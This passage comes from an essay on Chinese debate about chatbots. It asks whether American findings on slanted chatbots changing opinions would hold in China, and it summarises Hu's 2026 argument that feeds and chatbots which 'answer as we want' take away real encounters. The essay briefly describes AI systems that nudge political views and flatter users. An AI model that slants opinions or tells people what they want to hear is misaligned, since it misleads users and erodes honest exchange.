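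The results may not carry over to China. Americans who use a slanted chatbot also hear from rival newspapers and politicians, which may cancel much of a gradual influence. Chinese chatbots and newspapers all work under the same content rules, so a shared slant would meet less opposition and might build up over time. But many Chinese readers are long used to discounting official messages and could treat a chatbot the same way. Experiments on party politics are also a poor guide to a country where people don't choose between parties. Good measurements from China would be better evidence than this reasoning, but the papers by Zhang and by Zhan and Chen are conceptual and offer no comparable test.

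Hu's worry has since changed. In *AI时代，为什么要有“活人感”*, an August 2026 article for *China Youth Daily* about the feeling of being a living person, he argues that the greatest risk of life with algorithms, beyond information bubbles, is the loss of "encounters", meetings with something that we did not choose and can't control. Feeds show us what we like and chatbots answer as we want, whereas real people misunderstand us, refuse us and sometimes change us. Hu asks whether an online relationship can be as honest and open as one in person, and plainly doubts it. He gives no evidence that encounters are becoming rarer.

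In 2024 Hu feared that language models would change people's minds. His later fear is almost the opposite, that they may leave people's minds exactly as they are. A chatbot that openly disagreed with its users would complicate both fears. Hu would probably not call that conversation a real encounter, since he thinks an encounter needs another person with a will and limits of their own. But it might expose people to an argument they would not have seen in their feeds.
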